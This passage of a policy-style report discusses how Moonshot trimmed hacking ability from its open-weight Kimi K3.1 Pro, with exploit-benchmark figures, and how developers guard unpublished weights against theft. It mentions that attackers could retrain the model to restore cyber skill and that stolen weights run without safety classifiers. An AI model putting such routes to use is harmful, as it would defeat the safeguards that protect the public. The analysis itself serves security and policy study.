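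The US also controls only part of the chip supply. TechNode reported in November 2026 that Huawei had announced support for K3.1 Pro on two of its own systems. Restrictions on Nvidia chips may still limit how many people a Chinese company can serve, but they can't prevent it from running the model. A home user running a small Llama model doesn't need data-centre chips.

### Removing hacking skills before publication

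A developer has the most control over a model before it publishes the weights, and Moonshot used that time to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. The company announced the model on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. It said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

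*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking skill rising as training continued. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage of training, when the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both but kept ordinary programming, and it trained a comparison version with the security material and exercises left in.

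Moonshot tested the two versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an attack that would let it run any code it liked on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
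|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even with the cuts, K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. If the versions with and without the cuts were otherwise the same, the security material explains only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the rest came from training that Moonshot kept. This fits Anthropic's explanation that Mythos Preview was good at hacking because it was good at programming. A developer that wanted to remove the hacking skill entirely would probably have to make the model much worse at writing software, which is what most customers want it for.

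The benefit to the public is smaller than the 9.5-point drop suggests, because an attacker can choose another model. By Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scores less than five points below the uncut version. An attacker could also try to restore the skill by training K3.1 Pro on security material, much of which is public. Training takes more hardware and expertise than running the model, so the difficulty would deter an amateur more than a foreign intelligence service.

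Another weakness of Moonshot's release principle is that an open-weight model may be more useful to an attacker than a slightly more capable proprietary one, because it has no classifiers and no provider to ban the user. Moonshot had justified publication partly by saying that K3.1 Pro was behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. It replies that open weights also help defenders, such as a small organisation checking old software that nobody else has examined. That is a fair point, and Fable 5's classifiers block some legitimate work of this kind.

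The cuts were still worth making, since attackers need some extra effort to get around them and Moonshot said K3.1 Pro kept its general coding skills. Publishing the comparison was probably more valuable, because it shows other developers and regulators how much this method can do. Regulators may soon want such measurements. In October, China proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malware and limiting tools that find software flaws. If the final rules cover published weights, Chinese developers might have to prove what their models can't do before releasing them.

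### Protecting weights that nobody has published

A provider can reliably suspend a model only if nobody else has the weights. Theft would be especially serious for a model such as Fable 5, because the thief would get it without its classifiers.

In a 2024 report, the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and exploiting software flaws. It defined five levels of security and concluded that no company could yet reach the highest, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protections for its weights. These include requiring a second person to approve certain kinds of access and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had isolated some of its technology from other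 networks and blocked internet connections by default.

Limiting outgoing data slows theft because the files are so large. Developers seldom disclose the size of closed models, but suppose one is as large as Kimi K3, which takes up 1,561 GB. A thief could copy it in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying it would take nearly five months, and security staff would have a good chance of noticing.

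Anthropic designed its 2025 protections to stop criminals and most other attackers, but did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated governments or insiders. Most evidence on how well such measures work comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic has accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code and information about Mythos, which is not reassuring, but neither exposure involved weights.

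No theft of a leading closed model's weights seems to be publicly known. The closest case is probably from January 2024, when an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. As with Llama, the copy came from someone the developer had chosen to give the files to.

But companies don't always disclose break-ins. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023, and the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. A government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to run it secretly instead of posting it online, so the absence of known thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened.
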